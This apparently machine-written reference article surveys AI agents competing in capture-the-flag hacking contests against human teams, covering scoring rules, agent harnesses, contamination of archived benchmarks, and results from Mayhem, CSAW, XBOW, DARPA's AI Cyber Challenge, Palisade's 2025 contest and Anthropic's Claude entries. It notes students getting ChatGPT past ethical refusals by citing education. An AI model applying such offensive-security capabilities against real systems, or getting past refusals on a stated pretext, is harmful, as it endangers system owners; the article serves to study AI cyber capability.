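# AI agents in live capture-the-flag competitions against human teams

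## How a capture-the-flag contest works and what it means to enter an AI agent

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a hacking competition in which teams solve security puzzles within a time limit. Each puzzle hides a string of text, called the flag, which a team sends to a scoring server to prove it solved the puzzle. DEF CON, a hacker convention, has held a CTF since 1996, and hundreds of others now take place every year.

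Throughout 2025, Anthropic entered its Claude models in contests designed mainly for people, and other developers and researchers entered their own agents. An agent here is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides its next step in a loop. The developers and researchers published their agents' ranks. The meaning of a rank depends on how the organisers award points, who else was playing, and what the people behind the agent did while it ran.

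### Flags and formats

Most public contests use the Jeopardy format, according to *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The organisers post a board of separate challenges, each worth points. A challenge consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both. Teams can take the challenges in almost any order, and nothing one team does to a server should affect another team. An event usually lasts from one day to a few days.

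Flags follow a published pattern, so that software can check them without a judge. Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* gives `ictf{all_work_and_no_play_makes_AI_a_dull_bot}` as the sample flag for that contest, which is for school and undergraduate teams. Some organisers put random characters between the braces, and others put a joke or a phrase. A team that has recovered half of a phrase can sometimes guess the rest.

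Most challenges belong to one of five categories, which scoreboards list under short names:

- Cryptography (crypto): break an encrypted message, or exploit a flawed implementation of a cipher.
- Reverse engineering (re or rev): work out what a compiled program does and extract the flag from it.
- Web: exploit a website, often through its database queries, so that it returns the flag.
- Binary exploitation (pwn): make a program on a remote server misbehave, for instance by sending more data than its memory buffer can hold.
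- Forensics: find the flag in unfamiliar data, such as a corrupted file, a disk image or a recording of network traffic.

Whatever fits nowhere else goes under "misc".

Attack/defence is the older format. Each team runs the same vulnerable services, attacks those of the other teams and patches its own. It takes far more effort to set up, so it is now used mostly in invitational events and finals. *A New Order for a New Era*, by Order of the Overflow, describes the rules for the DEF CON 26 finals. The game ran in "ticks" of fixed length, and at the start of each tick the organisers placed new flags in every service. A team earned one attack point for each flag it took from a rival. It earned one defence point for each of its own services that stayed unexploited in a tick when exploits were succeeding. Attack and defence each made up 40% of the score. The other 20% came from "king of the hill"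 challenges, in which teams competed for the best solution. In each tick, the leaders got ten points and the runners-up got six. Teams sent their patches to the organisers, who tested each one and refused any that broke the service, so a team could not protect a weak service by switching it off.

In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) describes jeopardy scoring as absolute, meaning that a team has either solved a challenge or not. In attack/defence, a team's score also depends on what its rivals do during each tick. The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is a related but purely defensive contest in which student teams protect a network from attacks by the organisers' own specialists.

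### Points, ties and the world ranking

The simplest way to score a Jeopardy board is to fix the points in advance. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, did this at a university contest with 17 challenges, giving 300 points for an easy one, 500 for a medium one and 1,000 for a hard one. The weakness of this method is that organisers have to guess the difficulty before anyone has played, and they can guess wrong.

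Under dynamic scoring a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, so the field itself sets the price. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, a page from the manual of a widely used contest platform, gives a formula with three settings: an initial value, a minimum, and a "decay", the number of solves at which the challenge reaches its minimum. Rearranged a little, it is

value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²

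The software rounds the result up and never goes below the minimum. For example, a challenge that starts at 500 points, with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50, is worth 484 points after 10 solves, 400 after 25, 244 after 40, and 100 from the fiftieth solve on. The drop applies to every team, including those that solved the challenge in the first hour, so a team's total can fall during the contest. If many teams run agents that solve the same challenges, those challenges lose value for all teams, whether or not they use agents. CTFd doesn't count solves by hidden accounts towards the decay, so an organiser could run an agent in the background without changing anybody's points.

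There are other scoring curves. *Scoring providers*, in the manual for the rival platform rCTF, lists six that use the number of solves, the timing of the event, or both.

Ties go to the faster team. If two teams on CTFd both have 100 points, the one that got there first ranks higher, even if it was only five minutes earlier. Similarly, under the 2025 rules of picoCTF, a large contest for students, the team with the shortest time wins if more than one team solves every challenge. This rarely matters when the challenges are hard, but when they are easy, dozens of teams may solve them all, and speed then decides the top ranks.

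The website CTFtime lists upcoming contests, records their results and computes a yearly world ranking of teams. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) counted 192 online contests on the site between January and August 2025. According to CTFtime, the ranking formula uses a weight for each event, the team's place, and its points relative to the winner's. Only a team's ten best results in a year count.

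In the 2026 RITSEC CTF, a contest with 663 teams, losing a tie-break left the second team with a quarter fewer rating points than the winner. Both teams finished on 6,472 points, but CTFtime lists 97.28 rating points for the first and 72.96 for the second. The top four results all fit the formula event weight × (points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ place). The figures imply a weight of 48.64, so the winner gets 48.64 × (1 + 1) and the second team gets 48.64 × (1 + ½).

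### From picoCTF to DEF CON

Tang and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty in capture-the-flag contests. Contests for school pupils, such as picoCTF, use well-known weaknesses that take only a few steps to exploit. University contests such as CSAW are moderately hard, and DEF CON is for experts.

In practice, contests don't fit neatly into difficulty levels. picoCTF is for middle-school, high-school and college students aged 13 and over, in teams of up to five, and its 2026 edition ran from 9 to 19 March. It also has a category for "all other players", so its global scoreboard isn't limited to students. The student group that runs GPN CTF advertised the 2026 edition on CTFtime as having some easy challenges in each category but mostly hard ones. Tang and colleagues ran a contest with one or two challenges at about picoCTF's level and two or three close to DEF CON's.

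At the top level, DEF CON has two stages. The 2026 qualifier was a 48-hour online Jeopardy contest in May, open to any team that registered, with the finals in Las Vegas in August. CTFtime lists a rating weight of 63.22 for that qualifier and 69.00 for GPN CTF, which suggests that the weight is not a reliable measure of difficulty. For many events, the weight comes from a vote by the participating teams, excluding the winners, and CTFtime caps the weight a first-time event can receive.

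A percentile means little unless readers know which contest it comes from, because the top 5% at picoCTF are a different group of people from the top 5% at a DEF CON qualifier.

### One challenge through an agent's loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or contact a scoring server. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, does those things. The harness includes the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the code that fetches challenges and submits flags. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

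An invented beginner's challenge called Lunch Hour shows the division of labour. Its flags look like `demo{...}`. It has one file, `note.txt`, and its description reads, "The cook writes everything his own way."

The harness starts by downloading the file from the contest site into a container, a sealed-off working environment in which the agent can break nothing of value. It then builds the first prompt out of the description, the flag pattern and a list of the tools that the model may use. The model replies with a command to print the file. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation:

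`}qrrq_wd_dhw{rphg`

Now the model forms a hypothesis. The braces and underscores look like those of a flag, so perhaps the cook only replaced the letters, moving each one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model writes a short script that prints all 25 possible shifts. The harness executes the script, stops it if it hangs, trims the output if it is too long, and returns the result. Most of the lines are gibberish, but one is not:

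`}noon_ta_aet{omed`

The hypothesis was half right, since the line does contain words, but they run backwards. The model's next command reverses the string, which gives `demo{tea_at_noon}`, and the model calls the submission tool. The harness sends the flag to the scoring server and reports the result. If the flag is correct, the harness marks the challenge as solved and fetches the next challenge. If not, the harness adds the rejection to the conversation as further evidence, and the loop continues until the agent finds the flag or runs out of steps, time or money.

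A person could solve Lunch Hour with a pencil, but harder challenges take many more turns, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In its 2025 contests, Anthropic had Claude write a summary of its progress to a file whenever it came near that limit. A harness can also run several copies of a model on different challenges at the same time, as Anthropic's did, which has no close equivalent in a team of five students.

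An agent's result therefore depends heavily on its harness, and the same model in two harnesses is effectively two entrants on the scoreboard. Getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools and harnesses is called elicitation. A low rank may reflect poor elicitation as easily as a weak model.

### Three kinds of entry

"An AI entered the contest" can describe three arrangements, which differ in what people do between the start and the last flag.

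In an autonomous entry, no person helps solve a challenge once the agent is running. When Claude played a contest on the training site Hack The Box in March 2025, Anthropic's researcher started a script and went back to moving into his new apartment. The 2026 iCTF had a stricter version, in which teams uploaded their agents to the organisers' environment, where the agents had to solve the challenge alone. Both entries still required human work. Anthropic's staff gave Claude its tools before the contest began, while the iCTF students wrote their agents during the contest, because writing the agent was itself the challenge.

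The second arrangement is an agent with a human supervisor, who watches the runs and can move the agent to another challenge, suggest an idea or rewrite the prompt. Anthropic mentions that its staff could try new prompting strategies during a contest, and an entry that does so is no longer fully autonomous. The line between full autonomy and supervision is hard to draw exactly. Telling the agent that a mystery file looks like a disk image clearly reduces its autonomy, while restarting a crashed process probably doesn't, since a restart doesn't help solve the challenge. Deciding which failed challenges to retry falls somewhere in between, and an outsider can't classify the entry without a log of the interventions.

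In an AI-assisted team, people play the contest themselves and use models or agents that they can steer. The amount of work the AI does varies widely. The ban in LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, for example, lists agentic workflows, a ChatGPT browser window and Copilot autocomplete. Tang and colleagues deliberately distinguished AI-assisted people from autonomous agents. Their 41 human participants had a chat assistant, while the researchers ran the agents on the same challenges with a separate scoreboard.

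Few entries are clearly either an autonomous agent or a human team using AI. During picoCTF 2025, an Anthropic researcher sometimes typed challenges into a chat window and discussed them with Claude, and at other times gave Claude direct access to a computer with security tools. The final rank covered both approaches. In 2026, the organisers of UMassCTF described human teams whose agents clear the easy and medium challenges without any human engagement. Such a team looks like any other group of people on the scoreboard, though its agents may be handling half of the challenges on their own.

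### Archived benchmarks and contamination

The usual alternative to a live contest is an archived benchmark, a test set that researchers build from past contest challenges. NYU CTF Bench draws on contests from 2017 to 2023, and Cybench consists of 40 tasks from four competitions. But players publish write-ups explaining how they solved challenges, and CTFtime asks them to post copies so that later players can study them. This leads to contamination, which means that the tasks or their solutions are in the model's training data or available to it during the test. Lee and colleagues use the term only for memorised material and call looking up a solution during the test cheating. The scoring software cannot distinguish either from honest work because it checks only the string. As Milner, Shao and colleagues point out in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a correct flag can come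 from an exploit, memory, a web search or a lucky guess. Anthropic entered live contests partly because they offer new challenges with no published solution.

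## Machine and AI-assisted entries before 2025

The first program to compete on its own against human teams at the top level did so in the DEF CON finals in August 2016 and finished last. Over the next eight years, researchers compared several language models with human players, but in most cases a person guided the model or the researchers calculated its rank after the contest.

### Mayhem at the 2016 DEF CON finals

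The program was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company. It qualified by winning the Cyber Grand Challenge, an all-machine attack/defence tournament that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Over 100 US entrants had registered, according to Brumley (2018), a co-founder of ForAllSecure, and DARPA cut them to seven. An air gap kept the seven machines from getting outside help during the final. They played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive.

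DARPA (2016) described the challenges as custom software, full of hidden bugs, that nobody had analysed before. The scoring system used availability as a multiplier, so a machine whose services went down lost part of its other points. Mayhem had this problem in the middle of the game but still won, with 270,042 points to the second-placed machine's 262,036, according to Communications of the ACM.

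The DEF CON organisers then invited Mayhem to play against people for roughly the next 48 hours. Mike Walker, who ran the programme at DARPA, said that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking", though he thought automation might have an advantage in the first few minutes.

Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, while the winning team, PPP, had 113,555, according to LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the finals. But the 14th-place team was only 1,321 points ahead of Mayhem, less than 2%, and LegitBS noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

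The human teams also had to adapt to the machine. Vamosi recalls in *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, which Mayhem's maker produces, that the contest had to change before a machine could join. LegitBS called that year's game a drastic departure from previous years and promised to release tools for running Cyber Grand Challenge software, which suggests that the human teams were playing in the machine tournament's format. If so, Mayhem came last under fairly favourable conditions, though against some of the best teams in the world.

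Mayhem is still the clearest autonomous entry before 2025, because it competed live against experienced opponents and the organisers scored it. Its result is weak evidence about today's agents, since Mayhem was not a language model.

### Students steering ChatGPT at CSAW

In 2023, CSAW, the student-run security event at New York University, added a contest for people using language models, described in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Eight teams of one to three students tried challenges from the completed qualifying round of CSAW's main contest. They could search the web, talk to each other and use ordinary security tools, but the solutions had to come from a language model, and each team had to hand in its chat transcript as proof. All eight teams used ChatGPT.

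The best team solved 12 of 26 challenges and the weakest solved two. The teams recorded 49 solves in total, or about six each, which is also the average that Shao and colleagues give for the 1,176 teams in the main qualifier. That average is a low standard, since the median team in the qualifier scored 225 points and the top team scored 5,967.

The transcripts show that people did a lot of the work. One challenge required a script that turned a text file into a QR code, and both teams that solved it had told ChatGPT that they needed a QR code. Another team tried to leave the work to ChatGPT, instructing it to treat them as "simply a vessel" who would run programs and type in values. ChatGPT also refused some requests on ethical grounds until the students explained that they were solving the challenge for their education. A low score could therefore reflect the model's restrictions as well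 as its ability.

CSAW repeated the contest in 2024, and NYU Abu Dhabi lists it among the six competitions at its regional event that year. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that solved challenges made up 50% of the 2024 score, creativity 30%, and the presentation 20%. The 2023 rubric gave 50% to "scale", 30% to creativity, and 10% each to speed and a demonstration. Because judges scored more than flags, a high place at this contest is not comparable with a high place on an ordinary scoreboard.

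Teams could either steer a model or run an autonomous agent. In both cases, the rules CSAW published for a later edition allowed people to analyse the challenges, as long as the model produced the final solution. The organisers drew the challenges from CSAW's existing collections, so they banned public write-ups and read the logs. A team got no credit for a challenge if its log reached the correct flag without showing the steps that led there. The logs made it possible to tell which work was done by people and which by the model, which isn't possible for most later live entries. But every team used a language model, so there were no human-only teams to compete against.

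### Ranks on scoreboards that had already closed

A simpler way to compare a model with people is to run it on the challenges of a past contest, add up its points and see where that total would have placed. Shao and colleagues did this with the CSAW 2023 qualifier. *PentestGPT* (2023) did it with picoMini, a small contest by a student team and the university behind picoCTF. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) gives a position in picoCTF 2024 for CTFAgent, an agent that looks up hints in a database made from old write-ups. Its account of that test doesn't say whether the agent played while the contest was running.

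| System | Contest | Solved | Claimed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | picoMini | 9 of 21 | 24th of 248 |
| GPT-4, automated | CSAW 2023 qualifier | 12 of 26 | 135th of 1,176 |
| GPT-3.5, automated | CSAW 2023 qualifier | 6 of 26 | 588th of 1,176 |
| Mixtral, automated | CSAW 2023 qualifier | 5 of 26 | 613th of 1,176 |
| CTFAgent | picoCTF 2024 | 19 of 46 | top 23.6% of 6,957 |
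| Earlier NYU harness | picoCTF 2024 | 12 of 46 | top 47.2% of 6,957 |

These positions look better than they should, for a few reasons.

PentestGPT wasn't autonomous. It broke the task into steps and wrote commands, and a human tester carried them out and reported back. The researchers made five attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. Only two of the nine solved challenges were solved in all five attempts. Weighting each challenge by how often PentestGPT solved it gives about 720 points for an average single run, roughly half of the 1,400 that earned 24th place. Human teams can also retry a challenge, but they can't restart the whole contest. picoMini's challenges had also stayed online for anyone to practise on.

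The CSAW test ran without human help. GPT-4 could execute commands in a container, use a decompiler (which turns a compiled program back into something like source code) and check its own flags, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. The researchers ran it ten times on each challenge. Their success rates by category, which leave out the two forensics challenges, imply that an average single run solved between seven and eight challenges rather than 12. That would still beat the average human team but probably wouldn't be enough for 135th place.

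The researchers had also removed 11 of the original 37 challenges. One needed image input, one needed access to the chat service Discord, and nine were incident-response tasks that depended heavily on human involvement. They left the same challenges out of the human teams' scores, so both sides were scored on the same set, but the human teams lost points they had earned on the kind of work the model couldn't do.

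*NYU CTF Bench* (2024), which reran CSAW challenges from 2022 and 2023, shows how much such a rank can change. GPT-4 got 300 points in the 2023 qualifier, less than a quarter of the 1,319 that Shao and colleagues reported for it, and scored nothing in the 2023 finals or in either 2022 event. Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals with 1,500 points but scored nothing in 2023. These erratic results make it hard to say where either model would have finished in a live contest.

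The picoCTF comparison is more useful as evidence about harnesses. CTFAgent had better tools than the earlier NYU harness, including a stronger decompiler and a way to exchange messages with a remote server line by line, and it solved seven more challenges. Compared with human teams that also scored 1,875 points, CTFAgent did better in cryptography and reverse engineering but worse in web and miscellaneous challenges. The researchers attributed the weaker results to graphical tools that it couldn't use.

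### XBOW against five hired professionals

In August 2024 XBOW, a company that develops automated penetration testing, published a comparison of its system with human penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. XBOW had several testing firms write 104 web security tasks that were new to both sides, each with a flag to capture. It then hired five testers, from junior to principal level, from leading firms and gave them 40 hours to solve as many tasks as they could. Its own system attempted the same tasks without human intervention.

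The system solved 85% of the tasks. Federico Muttis, the best of the five people, had over 20 years of experience and also solved 85%. The next best person solved 59%. Between them, the five people solved 87.5%, about three tasks more than the system. On the hardest tasks, Muttis came first and the system second.

XBOW's system took 28 minutes. The company compares this with the 40 hours that the people "needed", but that was the time it had allowed them, and it doesn't say how quickly they found most of their flags. The system was certainly much faster, but the ratio of the two figures isn't a good measure of how much faster.

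This was arguably the fairest 2024 comparison of an autonomous system with skilled people, because the new tasks ruled out contamination. But it wasn't a contest. XBOW commissioned the tasks, chose the opponents, ran the test and reported the result, and it had a product to promote. Only five people took part, and the headline result depends on one of them. XBOW then released all 104 tasks to the public in *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), so others can check its work, but later models may have been trained on them.

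### The AI Cyber Challenge semifinal

The largest AI security event of August 2024 was the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held at DEF CON. Trail of Bits (2024), a security firm whose system qualified for the final, counted 39 teams. The teams built their systems beforehand, and the systems then had to find and repair flaws with no human players, within limits on time and computing resources.

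DARPA's experts planted new vulnerabilities in five real open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real, unplanted bug in SQLite3, a widely used database program. The seven best teams received $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems.

In the August 2025 final, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal. DARPA also reports that patching rose from 25% to 68%, and describes both figures as shares of the flaws that the systems had identified. But in the semifinal the systems patched 15 of the 22 flaws they identified, which is 68%. The 25% can only be a share of all the planted flaws, of which there must have been about 59.

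These numbers don't measure how a human team would have done. The contest was also about defence, and teams earned nothing for capturing a rival's flags.

### No known live entry in 2024

There seems to be no published record of an autonomous language-model agent competing against human teams in a live public contest in 2024. There may still have been some, since an unannounced entry would leave little trace on a scoreboard.

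Weak performance may be part of the explanation. In *Cybench* (2024), agents working without step-by-step guidance solved only tasks that human teams had solved in 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours. XBOW's figures from the same year look far better, but they come from a specialised system tested only on web tasks, and XBOW considered most vulnerabilities found in practice to be the easier kinds.

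Because of this gap, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, could present the March 2025 contest by their organisation, Palisade Research, as the first public one in which fully autonomous AI agents competed against experienced human teams in real time. The only similar competition they knew of was the AI Cyber Challenge. Taken literally, the claim does not account for Mayhem, which had played 14 human teams in 2016. It is more defensible for language-model agents, though Anthropic had already entered Claude in a defensive student contest on 8 February 2025 as a preliminary experiment.

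## The March 2025 contest staged between AI agents and human teams

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, organised the AI vs. Humans CTF with Hack The Box, which hosted the contest and supplied the challenges. For 48 hours from 15:00 UTC on 14 March 2025, AI agents and human teams worked on the same 20 challenges, shared one scoreboard and competed for a $7,500 prize pool. Four of the seven agents in Palisade's results solved 19 challenges, far more than Palisade had expected, and the best agent finished 20th among 403 registered teams.

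### Two categories and an easy board

All 20 challenges were in cryptography or reverse engineering. Petrov and Volkov write that Palisade wanted to make it as easy as possible for AI teams to compete, so it used challenges that a team could solve on its own computer, without connecting to a remote server.

This choice rules out most of what players do in web and binary exploitation, which is to probe a running service, read its replies and adjust when an attack fails. The contest also had no forensics or miscellaneous challenges. A high rank in this contest is therefore good evidence that an agent can break simple ciphers and take programs apart, but weak evidence that it can break into a server. A week later, Palisade's own agents did badly in a larger contest where about two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to another machine.

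The challenges were also fairly easy, with a difficulty of "Very Easy to Medium" listed on CTFtime. The event had a rating weight of zero there, so teams earned no points towards the world ranking. That may have kept some strong teams away, though several very experienced players entered.

To set the difficulty, Palisade ran React&Plan, an older agent of its own, on older tasks in Hack The Box's style and aimed for a level at which AI would solve about half of the new ones. React&Plan came out of Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF, an archived benchmark of high-school-level challenges, on which Palisade had reported solving 95%.

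The forecast of ten solved challenges was too low even for React&Plan, the agent it was based on, which solved 14 of the 20. The best agents solved 19. Petrov and Volkov say that the result "highlights the power of crowdsourcing". Outside entrants did beat React&Plan, but so did Palisade's second agent, and nearly half of the gap between the forecast and the best result arose because the challenges were easier for React&Plan than Palisade had intended.

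### Nine startups said no

Palisade invited 14 potential entrants, and two accepted. It had expected the most interest from startups that sell AI for offensive security, since a good result would let them advertise that their agent beats a certain share of humans. It invited nine such startups, but none took part and most didn't reply.

| Type of entrant | Invited | Accepted | Asked to join without an invitation | Named entries |
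|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive-security startups | 9 | 0 | 1 | CAI |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 | Cyagent |
| Frontier AI labs | 2 | 1 | 0 | FCT |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 | Imperturbable, Project S1ngularity |

Petrov and Volkov suggest that the startups either already had customers and didn't need public proof, or could build their reputation in other ways, such as through the rankings of bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. XBOW's system, for example, reached the top of the global leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform, that summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025).

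The contest tested agents from people who wanted to enter, plus two that Palisade ran itself, rather than the best security agents of March 2025. A company with a stronger agent may have chosen not to enter, so the results are a lower bound on what agents could do on this kind of challenge.

Palisade both organised and entered the contest, which is a weakness in the design, since one of its agents finished second among the AI teams in Palisade's own table. The risk of an unfair advantage seems small because Hack The Box supplied the challenges and Palisade had calibrated on older tasks. But Palisade helped choose the categories and the difficulty, so it knew more about the contest than its rivals did.

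### The standings

Petrov and Volkov give these results for the seven agents:

| Agent | Solved | Rank | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 | Custom harness, about 500 developer-hours |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 21 | Off-the-shelf Claude Code with a CTF prompt |
| FCT | 19 of 20 | 30 | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 of 20 | 33 | Modified EnIGMA and Claude Code, 17 developer-hours |
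| Cyagent | 18 of 20 | 34 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 of 20 | 65 | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 66 | Palisade's older agent |

Teams with the same number of solves were ranked by speed, as usual. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. CAI placed 20th, so it was the fastest of the teams that missed one challenge. The ranks imply that 14 teams finished with exactly 19 solves. Among these, Palisade's Claude Code was the second fastest, FCT was the 11th fastest and Imperturbable was the slowest. Cyagent was the fastest team with 18 solves.

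A group of human teams topped the scoreboard by solving every challenge. A mixed group of AI agents and human teams followed, one challenge behind.

Some later descriptions make the agents look better than this. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by CAI's developers, says that AI teams achieved "95% solve rates compared to 71% for top human teams". The 95% is the score of the best agents, while the seven agents in Palisade's table averaged 87%. The 71% can't describe the top human teams in any strict sense, since 19 human teams solved everything.

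The developers also took the scores as a sign that AI teams are more consistent than people. In their chart, most agents are close to 15,900 points, while human teams range from about 8,000 to 16,000. But a good agent could solve 19 of the 20 challenges and not the last, so almost any group of good agents would have finished close together. The human field was open to anyone, so it included beginners.

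### Six, seven or eight AI teams

Published counts of the teams differ. Petrov and Volkov count 158 teams that solved at least one challenge, 152 of them human and six AI. The six AI teams had seven agents because Palisade ran two. Anthropic counts 161 teams, and CAI's developers count 163 in their retrospective, where they also give their final rank as 21st instead of 20th. Hack The Box and Anthropic both count eight AI teams. Hack The Box reports that five of them solved 19 challenges, while Palisade's table lists four.

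Palisade's table appears to leave out one agent. Three individuals asked to join, but Palisade names only two of their entries, and a third would bring the total to eight. Anthropic also reports that Claude finished 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams, but the agent in 30th place in Palisade's table, FCT, is third among the AI teams. FCT was a frontier lab's entry, so it was very likely Claude. If it was, an unlisted agent also solved 19 challenges and finished between 22nd and 29th, though it is unclear why that agent is missing.

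The result is about equally impressive whether five of eight agents or four of seven solved 19 challenges. But a rank expressed as a percentage depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the 403 registered teams or the roughly 160 active ones.

### What 500 hours of work bought

The entrants put very different amounts of work into their agents. CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, is an open-source framework by Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot-security company. It divides a job among specialised agents that can hand tasks to one another, and gives them tools for running commands, searching the web and editing code. The CAI team told Palisade it had spent about 500 developer-hours on the harness.

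The person behind Imperturbable spent 17 hours. He or she took two existing tools, EnIGMA (a research agent for CTFs) and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), and wrote separate prompts for cryptography and reverse engineering. Most of the changes to these prompts had one of three aims:

- to stop the model from guessing a flag from what the words seemed to mean
- to make it inspect the files carefully before it chose a strategy
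- to steer it towards tools that a language model finds easier to use

Palisade did even less for its better agent, which was ordinary Claude Code with a prompt for solving CTF challenges.

All three solved the same number of challenges. *CAI*, an earlier paper on the framework (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), reports that CAI was faster, capturing its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. This lead earned CAI first place among the AI teams and a $750 prize, but raised it only one place on the overall scoreboard.

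The choice of harness still mattered. React&Plan also worked, but it solved five fewer challenges than Claude Code did for the same organisation. Although Palisade added very little to Claude Code, Anthropic had already put a lot of engineering into it. The results suggest that by March 2025 a general-purpose coding agent was already a good enough harness for easy and medium challenges that need no remote server. With challenges this easy, more work on the harness could improve little except speed.

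The top agents also probably ran on closely related models. Of the four with 19 solves, two used Claude Code and a third was probably Anthropic's own entry. The fourth, CAI, can run on various models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the seven its developers compared in a separate test, solving 19 of 23 challenges. The four scores may therefore depend heavily on one model family, so they aren't four independent confirmations that AI in general could perform this well.

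CAI, the winning agent, may not have been fully autonomous. Petrov and Volkov present the contest as one for fully autonomous agents, but CAI's developers describe their entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. Their framework lets a person interrupt the agent at any point and give it advice. In their own benchmarks, this helped most on complex challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, the two categories in this contest. They don't say how often anyone stepped in during the event.

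### How the best human teams kept up

Palisade expected the agents to have an advantage in speed, but they were faster only than most human teams, not the best ones. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a chart of the opening hours in which the median of the top three agents and the median of the top ten human teams rise almost together towards 20 solves in a little over two hours. Hack The Box likewise found that agents often solved a challenge within minutes of the first human team.

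Both the AI agents and the human teams solved challenges quickly. Axios reported that Claude solved 11 of 20 challenges in ten minutes and five more in the next ten. Axios didn't name the contest, but the details match this one. Anthropic corrected for Claude's late start and found that the fastest human team kept pace with it for about the first 17 minutes. CAI was the first team to solve the ThreeKeys challenge, and the human team M53 solved it four minutes later.

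Palisade was surprised by the human teams' speed and asked them how they had managed it. They answered that they were experienced competitors who already knew the standard techniques for such problems. One said he was "playing on a couple of internationally-ranked teams with years of experience". This explanation is plausible for an easy set of challenges, where an expert can recognise the type of puzzle at a glance and may have a script for it from an earlier contest. It also suggests that both the agents and the experts were fast because they had seen many puzzles of the same kind before.

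Team size doesn't explain the human performance. Many of the top teams had five members, but Heroes Cyber Security came second with two. The AI side could also add copies of a model, as Anthropic did. Hack The Box's article describes a limit of one agent per AI team as making the contest fairer, but then attributes the AI's success to "four agents", so it is unclear what limit applied, if any. Comparing the speed of two people with that of an unknown number of copies of a model is therefore unequal, and the imbalance makes the two people's result more impressive.

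The early standings were also more favourable to the agents than the final ones. CAI was sixth after three hours, when its developers switched it off, and 14 more teams had passed it by the end. Human teams kept working on the last challenge for the remaining 45 hours, and any team that solved it moved ahead of every agent, even if the team had been slow to solve the other 19.

### The challenge no agent solved

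Hack The Box offered two guesses about why the agents failed on the last challenge, and stressed that it had confirmed neither.

The first is that a solver had to capture the state of a program while it was running, for instance by copying its memory. Some programs keep the flag scrambled in the file and unscramble it only for a moment during execution, so reading the code isn't enough. Hack The Box argued that AI agents are bad at this because they analyse code as text and don't run it. That is wrong as a general description of the agents in this contest, since CAI had a tool for executing commands and Claude Code can also run programs. A weaker claim might still be true, that agents are bad at using a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it.

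The second guess is that the program was heavily obfuscated, meaning its author deliberately made it hard to read. A solver might have had to extract bytes from several places, put them in the right order, and rebuild them into working code before the program made sense. This explanation fits the category better, and a long chain of exact steps gives an agent many chances to make a mistake.

Later in the same article, Hack The Box blames the data format and recommends giving agents the ability to read images, which fits neither guess. It is odd that the company could only guess, since it had supplied the challenge and presumably had the solution. The article also lists web exploitation among the techniques the agents had mastered, although the contest had no web challenges.

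A simpler explanation for why no agent solved the challenge is that it was hard. Anthropic notes that it also had the lowest solve rate among human teams, at about 14% of those taking part. That is roughly 21 teams, 19 of which also solved every other challenge. Since most human teams failed it too, there is no need to assume a weakness specific to AI.

The contest also may not have shown the most the agents could do. CAI ran for only three of the 48 hours, so its failure shows only what it could do in that time. An agent that spent all 48 hours on the last challenge might have solved it, or might have kept repeating approaches that failed.

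## Claude in seven human competitions in 2025

The Hack The Box contest was one of seven live competitions that Anthropic's staff entered between February and June 2025. Five were capture-the-flag contests, and the other two were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), the purely defensive contest for student teams. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) lists all seven, including two in which Claude solved nothing.

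| Contest | Date in 2025 | Field | Solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC qualifier | 8 February | 28 teams | – | 10th |
| picoCTF | 7–17 March | 10,460 teams | 32 of 41 | 297th |
| Hack The Box, AI vs Human | 14–16 March | 161 teams | 19 of 20 | 30th |
| Western Regional CCDC final | 28 March (two-day event) | 9 teams | – | 6th |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Expert level | 0 | – |
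| DEF CON qualifier | 12–14 April | Expert level | 0 | – |
| Airbnb's invitational | 24–26 June | About 180 teams | 15 of 30 | 39th |

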